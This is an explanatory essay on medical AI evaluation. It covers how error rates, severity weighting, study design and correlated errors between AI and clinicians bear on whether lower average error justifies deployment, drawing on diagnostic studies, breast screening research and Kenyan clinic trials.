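# When lower average error than humans is not enough to justify deploying medical AI

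## How AI and doctors are compared

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work by finding patterns in past cases. Some programs mark possible tumours on a mammogram, some warn nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and newer ones, built on the language models behind chatbots, propose a diagnosis from a written history. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,357 AI devices by early December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Arguments for using such software usually start from studies in which researchers give doctors and the AI the same cases and count the mistakes.

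AI now often makes fewer diagnostic errors than doctors. A Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusually hard cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On emergency-room cases, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). People disagree about whether a lower error rate is enough to justify using a system on patients, because the average can improve while some patients, or even patients as a whole, end up worse off.

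### The measures, in 10,000 patients

In this example, a system looks for one disease in 10,000 people, of whom 100 have it. The prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is therefore 1%. The system gives each person a score, and somebody must choose the decision threshold, the score above which it flags a person for treatment or more tests. The table gives invented figures for the system at three thresholds. Its last row shows a rule that clears everybody without examining them.

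| Rule | Sick, flagged | Sick, cleared | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95 | 5 | 1,485 | 8,415 | 14.9% |
| Middle threshold | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 5.05% |
| High threshold | 75 | 25 | 99 | 9,801 | 1.24% |
| Clear everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the system correctly flags. At the middle threshold, it flags 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears, which at the same threshold is 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Average error is the share of all cases it gets wrong, counting every case and every kind of mistake equally. Here, 10 missed patients and 495 false alarms make 505 errors in 10,000 cases, or 5.05%.

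The rule in the table with the lowest average error never finds the disease. This can happen when the disease or cell type being looked for is rare. In the bone marrow samples doctors use to diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer, plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of all cells. Gitau (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that a program can therefore score well overall by classifying the other cells correctly, even if it does badly on the few that decide the diagnosis.

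Another reason to report both sensitivity and specificity is that a missed disease and a false alarm usually have different consequences, as Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) note in *Targeted test evaluation*. They add that a sensitivity figure alone is usually worthless for a test that produces a score, because moving the threshold can give any sensitivity.

All three thresholds in the table belong to the same system, and researchers often want one figure for the system as a whole. They plot its sensitivity against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold, and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and coin-tossing gives 0.5. Because the AUC covers every threshold, a hospital can't use it to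 work out how many patients the system will miss at the threshold the hospital picks. A doctor who answers only yes or no gives a single point on the plot, so whether an AI "beats" that doctor can depend on where someone set its threshold.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the disease is. At 1% prevalence, the middle threshold produces 585 alarms, of which 90 (about 15%) are real. At 20% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it produces 2,200 alarms, of which 1,800 (about 82%) are real. Researchers often include a higher proportion of sick patients in their test sets to save time, so alarms look far more reliable in the study than they will on the ward. Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Korevaar and colleagues stress that a test's accuracy typically varies with the clinical setting and with how people use it.

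Comparing AI with doctors requires knowing which patients actually have the disease. Researchers determine this with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the disease. Sometimes that is a biopsy, but sometimes it is only the opinion of other experts, in which case a score of 94% means that the program agreed with the panel 94% of the time. Gitau describes how a majority vote among experts hides their disagreement, so that a borderline cell is recorded as if the experts had agreed on it.

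### Advising, sorting and deciding alone

An AI can advise a clinician who still judges every case. It can sort cases by which go to a specialist first, which get a second look, and which get none. Or it can decide alone. These roles roughly match the three that *Addressing the need for economic modelling* sets out for any new test: an add-on to existing tests, a triage step before them, or a replacement.

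A test's role determines what counts as good performance. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 30%. Applied to the 10,000 people above, it would wrongly flag 6,930 healthy people, an average error of 69%. It could still be very useful, because it would spare the other 2,970 healthy people further investigation and miss only one sick patient in a thousand.

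Official classifications sort medical software by how much it does without a doctor. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, revised its scheme in May 2026. In its *CPT Appendix S*, "assistive" software points out relevant data, "augmentative" software produces a score or measurement, and "autonomous" software reaches its own conclusion. The autonomous class has three levels. At the lowest, a doctor must accept or reject each recommendation. At the middle level, the doctor has a chance to stop an action before it happens. At the highest, the software starts treatment and continues unless a doctor steps in.

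*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper from August 2026, suggests a similar ladder for generative AI but sets no rules. According to the summary in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the steps are software that does not direct action, software that directs it, software that acts under supervision, and fully autonomous software.

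Programs that sort scans are hard to place on such scales. A program that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans leaves every decision to them. If it removes low-risk scans from their list, it has decided those cases alone, whatever it is called. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, used an arrangement between these two, in which the AI's score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

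A study of AI in one role is weak evidence about how it would perform in another. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Eleven compared AI alone with human readers, six compared readers with and without AI, and four did both. Comparing AI alone with human readers gives evidence about whether it could take over some of the reading. It doesn't show how AI's advice affects radiologists' judgment, and most people propose using AI as an adviser.

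### Three kinds of evidence

In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of past cases outside normal practice, and researchers score the AI on the same set. The design is inexpensive, and it is fair in that everyone judges the same cases. Microsoft's test is similar. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 published cases into step-by-step simulated encounters. But published cases are chosen because they are unusual, and the simulation leaves out fatigue and the pressure of other patients waiting. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such tests to a medical licensing exam because they isolate reasoning and leave out most of clinical practice.

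In a retrospective test, researchers run the AI over stored records and compare its answers with what doctors recorded or with what later happened to the patients. These tests can include very large numbers of ordinary patients. But the AI's output did not affect their care, so the test cannot show how staff would have responded to it. Some records are also incomplete or unclear, and researchers who drop them tend to end up with easier cases.

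A prospective study follows patients from the moment they arrive, with the method of analysis fixed beforehand. The strongest form is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI and compare their outcomes. A weaker form is shadow deployment, one of the methods in the FDA's paper, in which the software runs on live patients but staff do not see its answers. This tests accuracy under real conditions but does not show how clinicians would use the advice.

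The choice of study design can greatly affect how accurate an AI appears. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies, with 94,510 patients, of software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a heart attack. Sensitivity was 92.3% and the AUC 0.98 in the retrospective studies, compared with 66.2% and 0.87 in the prospective ones. Of 100 heart attacks, the software would miss about 8 by the first estimate and 34 by the second.

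Study design is not the only possible explanation for the gap. Only three of the ten studies were prospective, they enrolled different patients, and the uncertainty range for their AUC runs from 0.56 to 0.97. The mix of heart attack types may also explain part of the gap, since sensitivity was 94.4% for the type that shows clearly on the trace and 65.0% for the type that often does not, but hospitals cannot choose which type their patients have.

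Prospective evidence is the scarcest of the three. In the radiology review, 18 of the 21 studies were retrospective or cross-sectional, one was a randomised trial, and none measured patients' health outcomes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 305 had a stated method of data collection, and for 252 of those it was purely retrospective. Six of the 691 had a randomised trial. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* gathers 54 randomised trials from 2017 to 2025. These are few for the number of products, and they cover conditions ranging from diabetes to depression.

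### The argument from average error

The case for using the more accurate system is strong, because a missed cancer does the same damage whether a person or a program missed it. Suppose doctors misjudge 600 of every 10,000 patients and an AI misjudges 400. A hospital that keeps relying on its doctors then misjudges 200 more patients in every 10,000 than it would with the AI. Those patients are misjudged even if the hospital thinks of keeping its old practice as doing nothing. If the errors are serious, some patients will die because the hospital refused the better system or waited for a perfect one.

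The argument for deploying medical AI is stronger where doctors are scarce. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Tradeoffs' *We Can’t Afford All These Humans* (2026) that people with good insurance can get in to see a doctor, while many others cannot and end up in the emergency room. He says his own hospital "cannot hire radiologists fast enough". For patients affected by these shortages, the alternative to an imperfect AI may be a late answer or none. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, where they expect AI alone to outperform doctors working with AI.

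One reply, which John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, makes in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, is that diagnosis is only a part of medicine. That may be so, but if software reads mammograms with fewer mistakes than doctors, the argument for using it still holds for that task.

Its weak points are easier to see in arithmetic. Total harm is *N* × *e* × *h*, where *N* is the number of patients, *e* the error rate and *h* the average harm that one error does. *N* is the same with or without the AI. If *h* is the same as well, a lower *e* must mean less harm. So the argument needs the *e* from the study to hold in the hospital, and it needs everything else to stay still. Spelled out, that comes to five premises:

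1. Errors are equally harmful. In the table, moving from the middle threshold to the high one removes 396 false alarms and adds 15 missed patients. Average error records this as a large improvement. Whether it is one depends on the disease.
2. The test setting matches practice: the patients, the equipment and the doctors in the study resemble those in the hospital.
3. The AI's errors are independent of the remaining safeguards. A second reader or a sceptical nurse catches many mistakes before they do damage. If the AI fails on the very cases that these people also miss, more of its mistakes reach the patient.
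4. No group of patients ends up worse off.
5. Clinicians go on working as before. They look as carefully as they did without the AI, and they keep the skills they had.

Unlike the other premises, the premise about groups can be false even if total harm falls. In that case, the claim that patients have nothing to object to is also false, because some of them would be worse off so that others could benefit.

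A failed premise does not show that a hospital should reject an AI. The ECG software that finds 66% of heart attacks, rather than 92%, may still find more than current methods, which Gaelzer and colleagues describe as not sensitive enough, but checking this would require measuring both in the same patients. A premise can also fail in the AI's favour. The AI's extra mistakes may be mild or quickly spotted by a colleague, and doctors at the end of a night shift may do worse than the rested volunteers in a reader study. When a premise fails, the average does not settle the question, and the true difference between AI and doctors can be smaller or larger than the study suggested.

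## From an error rate to harm: which errors, and against which doctors

Because some errors do far more damage than others, estimating harm means separating the types of error and weighting each by its severity:

*H* = *f*₁ × *s*₁ + *f*₂ × *s*₂ + …

Here *H* is the expected harm per patient, *f*₁ is how often one type of error occurs, *s*₁ is the average harm that one such error does, and the sum runs over every type. The error rate is the sum of the frequencies alone, so it can fall while *H* rises if the errors that remain are the severe ones.

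In the earlier example, doctors misjudge 600 of every 10,000 patients and an AI misjudges 400. Suppose this happens at an urgent-care clinic where the only possible errors are ordering an unneeded test and sending home somebody with an emergency. The comparison below uses an invented split between the two types of error and counts one missed emergency as 24 unneeded tests.

| | Unneeded tests | Missed emergencies | All errors | Weighted harm |
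|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 560 | 40 | 600 | 1,520 |
| AI | 300 | 100 | 400 | 2,700 |

The AI makes a third fewer errors but does 78% more harm if a missed emergency counts as 24 times as bad as an unneeded test. The weight of 24 is a judgement, but the conclusion holds for much lower weights. Switching to the AI avoids 260 unneeded tests and adds 60 missed emergencies, so it does more harm as long as a missed emergency is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an unneeded test.

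A small study would probably not reveal the problem. In 300 cases, the doctors would miss about one emergency and the AI about three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Conversely, the earlier triage test could be very useful despite its average error of 69%.

### Severity in the advice of language models

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded the errors in language models' medical advice by severity. They took 100 real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. Ratings in the middle are for actions of uncertain value. A model can therefore err by recommending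 something harmful (commission) or by leaving out something the patient needs (omission).

In a revised version from 2026, an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and kept one at which the ranking of the models stayed stable. The weights are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how much worse patients would fare.

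In the first version, which covered 31 models, the weakest gave advice with at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. A do-nothing control, which only ever recommended reassurance, did so in about 29%. In the revision, with newer models, the range was 2.9% to 24.6%, against 37% for doing nothing. Because the do-nothing figure also changed, the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. In both versions, every model did better than doing nothing by this measure. But when errors are counted rather than affected patients, the weakest models in the first version did worse than doing nothing. They made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing, because one patient could be subject to several errors.

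Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors in the first version and more than 80% in the revision. This matters for a doctor checking the AI's advice, because every item on the list may be sensible while the crucial test is missing. The true share may be lower. Wu and colleagues note that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model's answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being reminded.

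Scores on knowledge tests predicted these errors poorly. Models' safety scores, which weight errors by severity, did not correlate significantly with their scores on a standard set of medical exam questions, and correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with their scores on two general AI benchmarks.

The best models still outperformed doctors when errors were weighted by severity. Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 percentage points above theirs, and the weakest model's was 19.2 points below. So a hospital cannot conclude that one model is safe because another did well.

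The revision adds a randomised study from April 2026 in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional references, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The score combined the share of a doctor's recommendations that the experts endorsed with the share of needed actions the doctor included, both weighted by severity. AI assistance raised the score significantly, even though many doctors made little use of the tool. All of this work measures potential harm in written plans. No patient received the advice, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of real injury.

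### What the doctors were not allowed to do

Doing nothing is the right comparison for a patient who would otherwise get no specialist advice. For patients who would otherwise have seen a doctor, the result depends on which doctor and under what conditions. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to become the best form of care, and their essay cites two studies in which AI beat doctors by a wide margin, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). One study tested Google's AMIE, a language model adapted for medical consultations, and the other tested Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

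AMIE and a group of 20 primary care physicians each consulted by text chat with actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. According to a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, AMIE's leading diagnosis was right 78% of the time and the physicians' 66%. Judges also rated AMIE's questions about symptoms in other parts of the body favourably in 88% of consultations, compared with 35% for the physicians.

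The physicians could not see, hear or examine the patient, and they were not used to working by text chat. A consultation by video or in person would restore much of what they normally rely on. I would expect the gap in questioning to shrink most, since typing every question is slow for a person but quick for a language model.

 

Two later studies of Google systems also found that the AI did better than doctors. One used skin images and heart traces, and the other covered managing illness over several visits. Both kept the text chat, so neither tested how that format affected the comparison.

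In the orchestrator, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. Nori and colleagues compared it with 21 US and UK physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest of the 304 cases and got 19.9% right. The orchestrator scored 79.9% at a lower cost in tests, and 85.5% when set up for accuracy alone.

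These cases came from a medical journal and the answers were online, so the researchers barred the physicians from search engines, language models and other online medical sources. The physicians also worked without colleagues, and as generalists they would normally have referred many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison. References and specialists would surely raise the physicians' 19.9%, though nobody has measured by how much. The cases have known answers largely because other doctors eventually worked them out, with more time and help than the 21 physicians had. Still, the best of the 21 reached only 41%, so references and specialists would have to improve the physicians' results a great deal to close the gap.

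The study also could not measure false alarms, because none of the cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint. The test did not penalize a system for being quick to suspect rare diseases, but such a system could do worse in an ordinary clinic.

The third comparison began as a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. *Science* published it in 2026 without "superhuman" in the title. The published version covers six experiments with OpenAI's o1 model and more than 100 physicians in internal, emergency and primary care medicine. The model scored 89% on decisions about treatment and further care, compared with 34% for physicians, and 97% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74%.

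The gap was smaller on real emergency patients, the source of the 67% and 55% in the previous section. The model was right or nearly right on 51 of the 76 patients, and the physicians on 42. The test used only text, which left out scans and whatever a doctor learns by looking at the patient. With so few patients, a different sample could widen the gap or close it. The counts also don't show whether the model's 25 misses were more dangerous than the physicians' 34, so a severity-weighted score could favour either side.

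A fairer test would also use a newer AI model, which would probably score higher than the ones these systems ran on. The fairness of the original baseline also depends on where the AI would be used. A generalist in a remote clinic, with no specialist to call, works in conditions similar to those of Microsoft's 21 physicians. The same result is much weaker evidence of what patients would gain at a teaching hospital.

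### Fewer errors and the same outcomes in Kenya

Fewer errors in a fair comparison would not show whether patients get better. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested this twice with AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

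*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, or one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

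Two physicians who graded the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict, though random disagreement would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the graders saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the graders. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which is a drawback in a busy clinic.

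Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. The treatment error figures imply that graders found an error in more than half of the visits without AI. If about 4% of patients were still unwell a week later, most of those errors cannot have made a difference that patients noticed by then. Some may have caused harm that takes longer to appear, or harmed other people, as unnecessary antibiotics do by encouraging resistance.

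The second study was a separate randomised trial designed around patients' outcomes, with Penda as the clinical partner. Its sponsor, the global health non-profit PATH (2025), announced it on 11 March, while the first study was still running. According to epocrates, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda employs little more than 100 clinical officers, so many probably took part in both studies. Some in the trial's control group may therefore have already learned from the tool, which would make its effect look smaller.

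Graders again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had AI Consult. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The difference was not statistically significant, and hospital admissions and deaths were similar. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% fall in failures, also not significant. A statistical adjustment for differences between the groups could explain why one figure shows a rise and the other a fall, but neither account mentions one.

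The trial was too small to settle the matter. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 treatment failures, and chance alone can easily change that number by 10 or 20. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco and a co-author of the NOHARM benchmark, uses the trial in his reply to Emanuel and colleagues. Researchers have long judged healthcare by its structures, its processes (what clinicians do) and its outcomes (what happens to patients). In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he argues that decades of quality-improvement work have shown that better process scores don't necessarily mean better care. Some process measures predict outcomes well, but hospitals have adopted others on weak evidence. Most studies in which AI beats doctors measure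 processes such as choosing tests or naming a diagnosis, often with simulated patients.

His argument is a good reason not to treat fewer graded errors as proof of benefit. It is a weaker reason to think there was no benefit, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and a two-week outcome misses slower harm. Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinical officers, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have recovered from the cold within 14 days, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

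## Correlated errors between AI, clinicians and hospitals

The alert about the baby's heart rate helped because the software caught something the clinician had missed. If the software had missed it too, the baby would have gone home despite both checks. A second reader's value depends on whether it is right in the cases the first gets wrong, which average error doesn't measure.

Two readers have correlated errors when they get the same cases wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. Their double-fault rate is the share of cases that both get wrong.

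### How a more accurate reader can make a worse pair

Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists each examine the same mammogram. Suppose a programme recalls a woman for more tests whenever either of them flags her scan. It then misses a cancer only if both readers miss it. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of cancers that the two readers miss, the share that both miss is

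joint misses = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + φ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is what both readers would miss if their errors were independent. The second accounts for the correlation between their errors, φ (phi), which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the readers miss exactly the same cancers. φ is negative when each reader tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose two radiologists each miss 25% of cancers. If their errors were independent, they would jointly miss about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). Here they jointly miss 15%, so the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.47. The programme then replaces one radiologist with an AI that misses only 20% of cancers. But the AI tends to miss the same cancers as the remaining radiologist (φ = 0.69), so the new pair jointly misses 17%. The table shows the results for 100 cancers.

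| | Two radiologists | Radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both find it | 65 | 72 |
| Only the remaining radiologist misses it | 10 | 8 |
| Only the other reader misses it | 10 | 3 |
| Both miss it | 15 | 17 |

The remaining radiologist misses 25 cancers whether paired with the departed colleague or the AI. The colleague caught 10 of those and the AI catches 8, so the pair now misses 17 cancers instead of 15. The AI is the better reader on its own, but its advantage lies entirely in cancers that the remaining radiologist finds anyway.

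Because the AI is more accurate than the radiologist it replaces, its errors can overlap somewhat more with the remaining radiologist's without making the pair worse than two radiologists. At the old φ of 0.47, the new pair would miss only 13% of cancers, and it does worse than two radiologists only if φ is above about 0.58. A programme that has measured only the AI's accuracy can't tell whether φ is above that threshold.

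Radiologists can miss the same cancers without influencing each other, because some cancers are harder to see. Suppose a fifth of cancers are hard, and each radiologist misses 85% of the hard ones and 10% of the rest, or 25% overall. If two radiologists' errors are independent within each type, both miss 72% of the hard cancers and 1% of the others, or about 15% of all cancers. An AI that often missed the same hard cancers would share many of the radiologists' errors for the same reason.

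Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts. They had assumed that if separate teams each wrote a version of the same program, the versions would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained theoretically that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for any program.

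Under this recall rule, overlap in false alarms reduces unnecessary recalls, whereas overlap in missed cancers leaves more cancers undetected. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women and their errors are independent, the programme recalls almost 10% of healthy women. If each still wrongly flags 5%, but 3% are flagged by both, it recalls only 7%. A hospital therefore needs to measure overlap separately for sick and healthy patients.

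### What researchers have measured in breast screening

The radiologists in the example resemble real ones. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 418,041 women in which single readers found 73% of cancers, and double reading followed by a consensus discussion found 85%. If the readers' errors had been independent and every flag had led to a recall, double reading would have found about 93%. Some of the shortfall may come from the discussion, where radiologists can dismiss a correct flag.

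Jiang and colleagues tested whether AI also does worse on the cancers that radiologists miss. They used 729 cancers from Australia's screening programme, all in women whose previous mammogram two radiologists had passed as normal. Experts reviewing those earlier scans judged that the original readers had missed visible signs in about a quarter of the cases. The better of two AI models failed to find 17% of these missed cancers, compared with 10% of the others.

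The paper's description does not make clear whether the AI read the earlier scans or the later ones, on which the cancers had more time to grow. If it read the earlier scans, its 83% success rate would mean that it caught most of the cancers two radiologists had overlooked, which would make it a valuable third reader despite the overlap. The same rate on the later scans would show much less about what the AI could have caught in time.

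The gap also depended on how well the models suited the local images. Before Jiang and colleagues retrained the better model on Australian mammograms, it found 69% of the missed cancers and 78% to 82% of the others. Retraining roughly halved the gap.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for differences between the errors. From a collection of 1,829 examinations, they selected 15 cancers that the AI missed and at least one radiologist flagged, and 11 for which the reverse was true. The cancers that the AI missed were small, with a median size of 9 mm. Those that radiologists missed had a median size of 21 mm. The AI may have struggled with small, faint cancers, while the radiologists sometimes overlooked large ones. This suggests that the two can complement each other, but the researchers chose only cases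 of disagreement, so their sample can't show how often AI and radiologists fail together.

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next one is due. They are better suited to this question because the programme had cleared all of these women. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave 119 such mammograms from Switzerland to three radiologists and, separately, to an AI that scores each scan from 0 to 100. The radiologists now saw suspicious signs in 37 of them and none in the other 82. The AI gave a score of 50 or more to 51% of the 37 and 13% of the 82. According to the paper's reference figures, 13% of women without breast cancer also score that high, so at that threshold the AI flagged the cancers radiologists couldn't see no more often than it flags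 healthy women.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 46 interval cancers from Norway. An AI marked the right spot in 16 of them, including five of the eight that radiologists considered obvious in retrospect, but only one of the 19 in which they saw nothing worth a recall even when they knew where the cancer was.

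These results suggest that AI can make up for some human lapses but adds little where human readers cannot see a cancer. They don't prove that AI and human readers have the same blind spot, because some of the invisible cancers had probably not grown enough to leave any sign on the scan.

An AI flag might not have helped detect the visible cancers either, because radiologists had already flagged many of the scans. They discussed 23 of the 37 suspicious Swiss scans at a consensus conference during the original screening and sent 15 of those women for further tests, but the programme still missed the cancers.

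None of these studies can be used to calculate φ in the formula, because each selected its cases by who had found or missed the cancer. Calculating φ would require independent answers from both readers on an unselected series of patients.

### Physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) compared five language models with physicians on 2,133 short written case descriptions from an online platform. Each model listed up to five possible diagnoses per case, and the physicians supplied 40,762 lists in total.

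The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. The φ calculated from the published figures is about 0.3 for both the best and the worst model, well below the 0.47 for the two radiologists in the example.

This moderate overlap let the groups do better than their members. Adding one physician's list improved every model's result, although four of the five models outperformed the average physician. However, Zöller and colleagues combined the lists with a formula, so no physician had to decide whether to believe a model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the overlap may differ for newer ones. The cases came from a teaching platform, whose editors may have left out both very rare and very ordinary problems.

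When a diagnosis has many possible answers, readers can be wrong in different ways. If a physician suspects pneumonia and a model suspects heart failure, but the patient has a blood clot in the lung, the disagreement at least gives the physician a reason to look again. If both suspect pneumonia, the second opinion reinforces the mistake. Zöller and colleagues found that a physician and a model rarely put the same wrong diagnosis first, while two models made the same wrong first choice much more often. In screening, where the answer is only yes or no, two readers who both miss a cancer always give the same wrong answer.

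A model that has seen the physician's answer is a less independent second reader. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the model's analysis first. The other group first gave the model its own answers, and the model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them.

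The researchers then checked a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. The 3% is roughly how often the lists would match if neither had influenced the other. The instruction to work independently was evidently not enough to keep the physician's answers from influencing the model's.

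The sample is small, and the researchers decided on this analysis only after noticing the pattern. The model also listed five diagnoses and the physicians three, so it could repeat all of theirs and still add two. The copying made the second opinion less independent, but physicians still benefited from it. Their scores rose from 75% with ordinary references to 82% when the model answered second and 85% when it answered first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

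A hospital could prevent the model from copying the physician's answer by running the model first. The physician's influence is harder to remove when the model works from the physician's notes, as AI Consult did in Kenya. If a clinician doesn't listen to a child's chest, the notes contain no chest findings, and the model has to assess the case without them. Clinicians can also defer to the AI, which makes their errors overlap even if they would have erred on different cases when working alone.

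### Auditing a pair before deployment

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure this overlap on its own patients before it adopts a language model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without the model. The hospital then gives a fixed version of the model the same information and scores both answers against a reference standard agreed in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 invented cases:

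| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The observed rate is 1.5%, or 2.1 times that. The correlation between their errors (φ) is only about 0.10, but when errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the number of cases that both get wrong.

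Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital decide in advance how much overlap in errors it will tolerate. Their example limit is 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and the pair in the table exceeds it. They also recommend a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm, such as strokes.

That limit could lead a hospital to reject a useful tool. The clinicians in the example make 95 errors, and the model is right in 80 of those cases. If the hospital sends every disagreement to a second clinician, as Amoei and colleagues recommend, and that clinician always settles it correctly, 15 errors remain. Independent errors would have left about 7, but a hospital that rejects the model still has 95. The real gain would be smaller, because the second clinician would sometimes be wrong and would have to review at least 140 of the 1,000 cases.

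A fairer limit would depend on what the AI replaces. If it replaces a second radiologist, the hospital should compare the double-fault rate of the AI and the remaining radiologist with that of the existing pair. The two radiologists in the earlier example jointly miss 2.4 times as many cancers as independent readers would, so they would fail the audit too. If the patient would otherwise see only one clinician, it matters more how many of that clinician's errors the AI catches without adding too many of its own.

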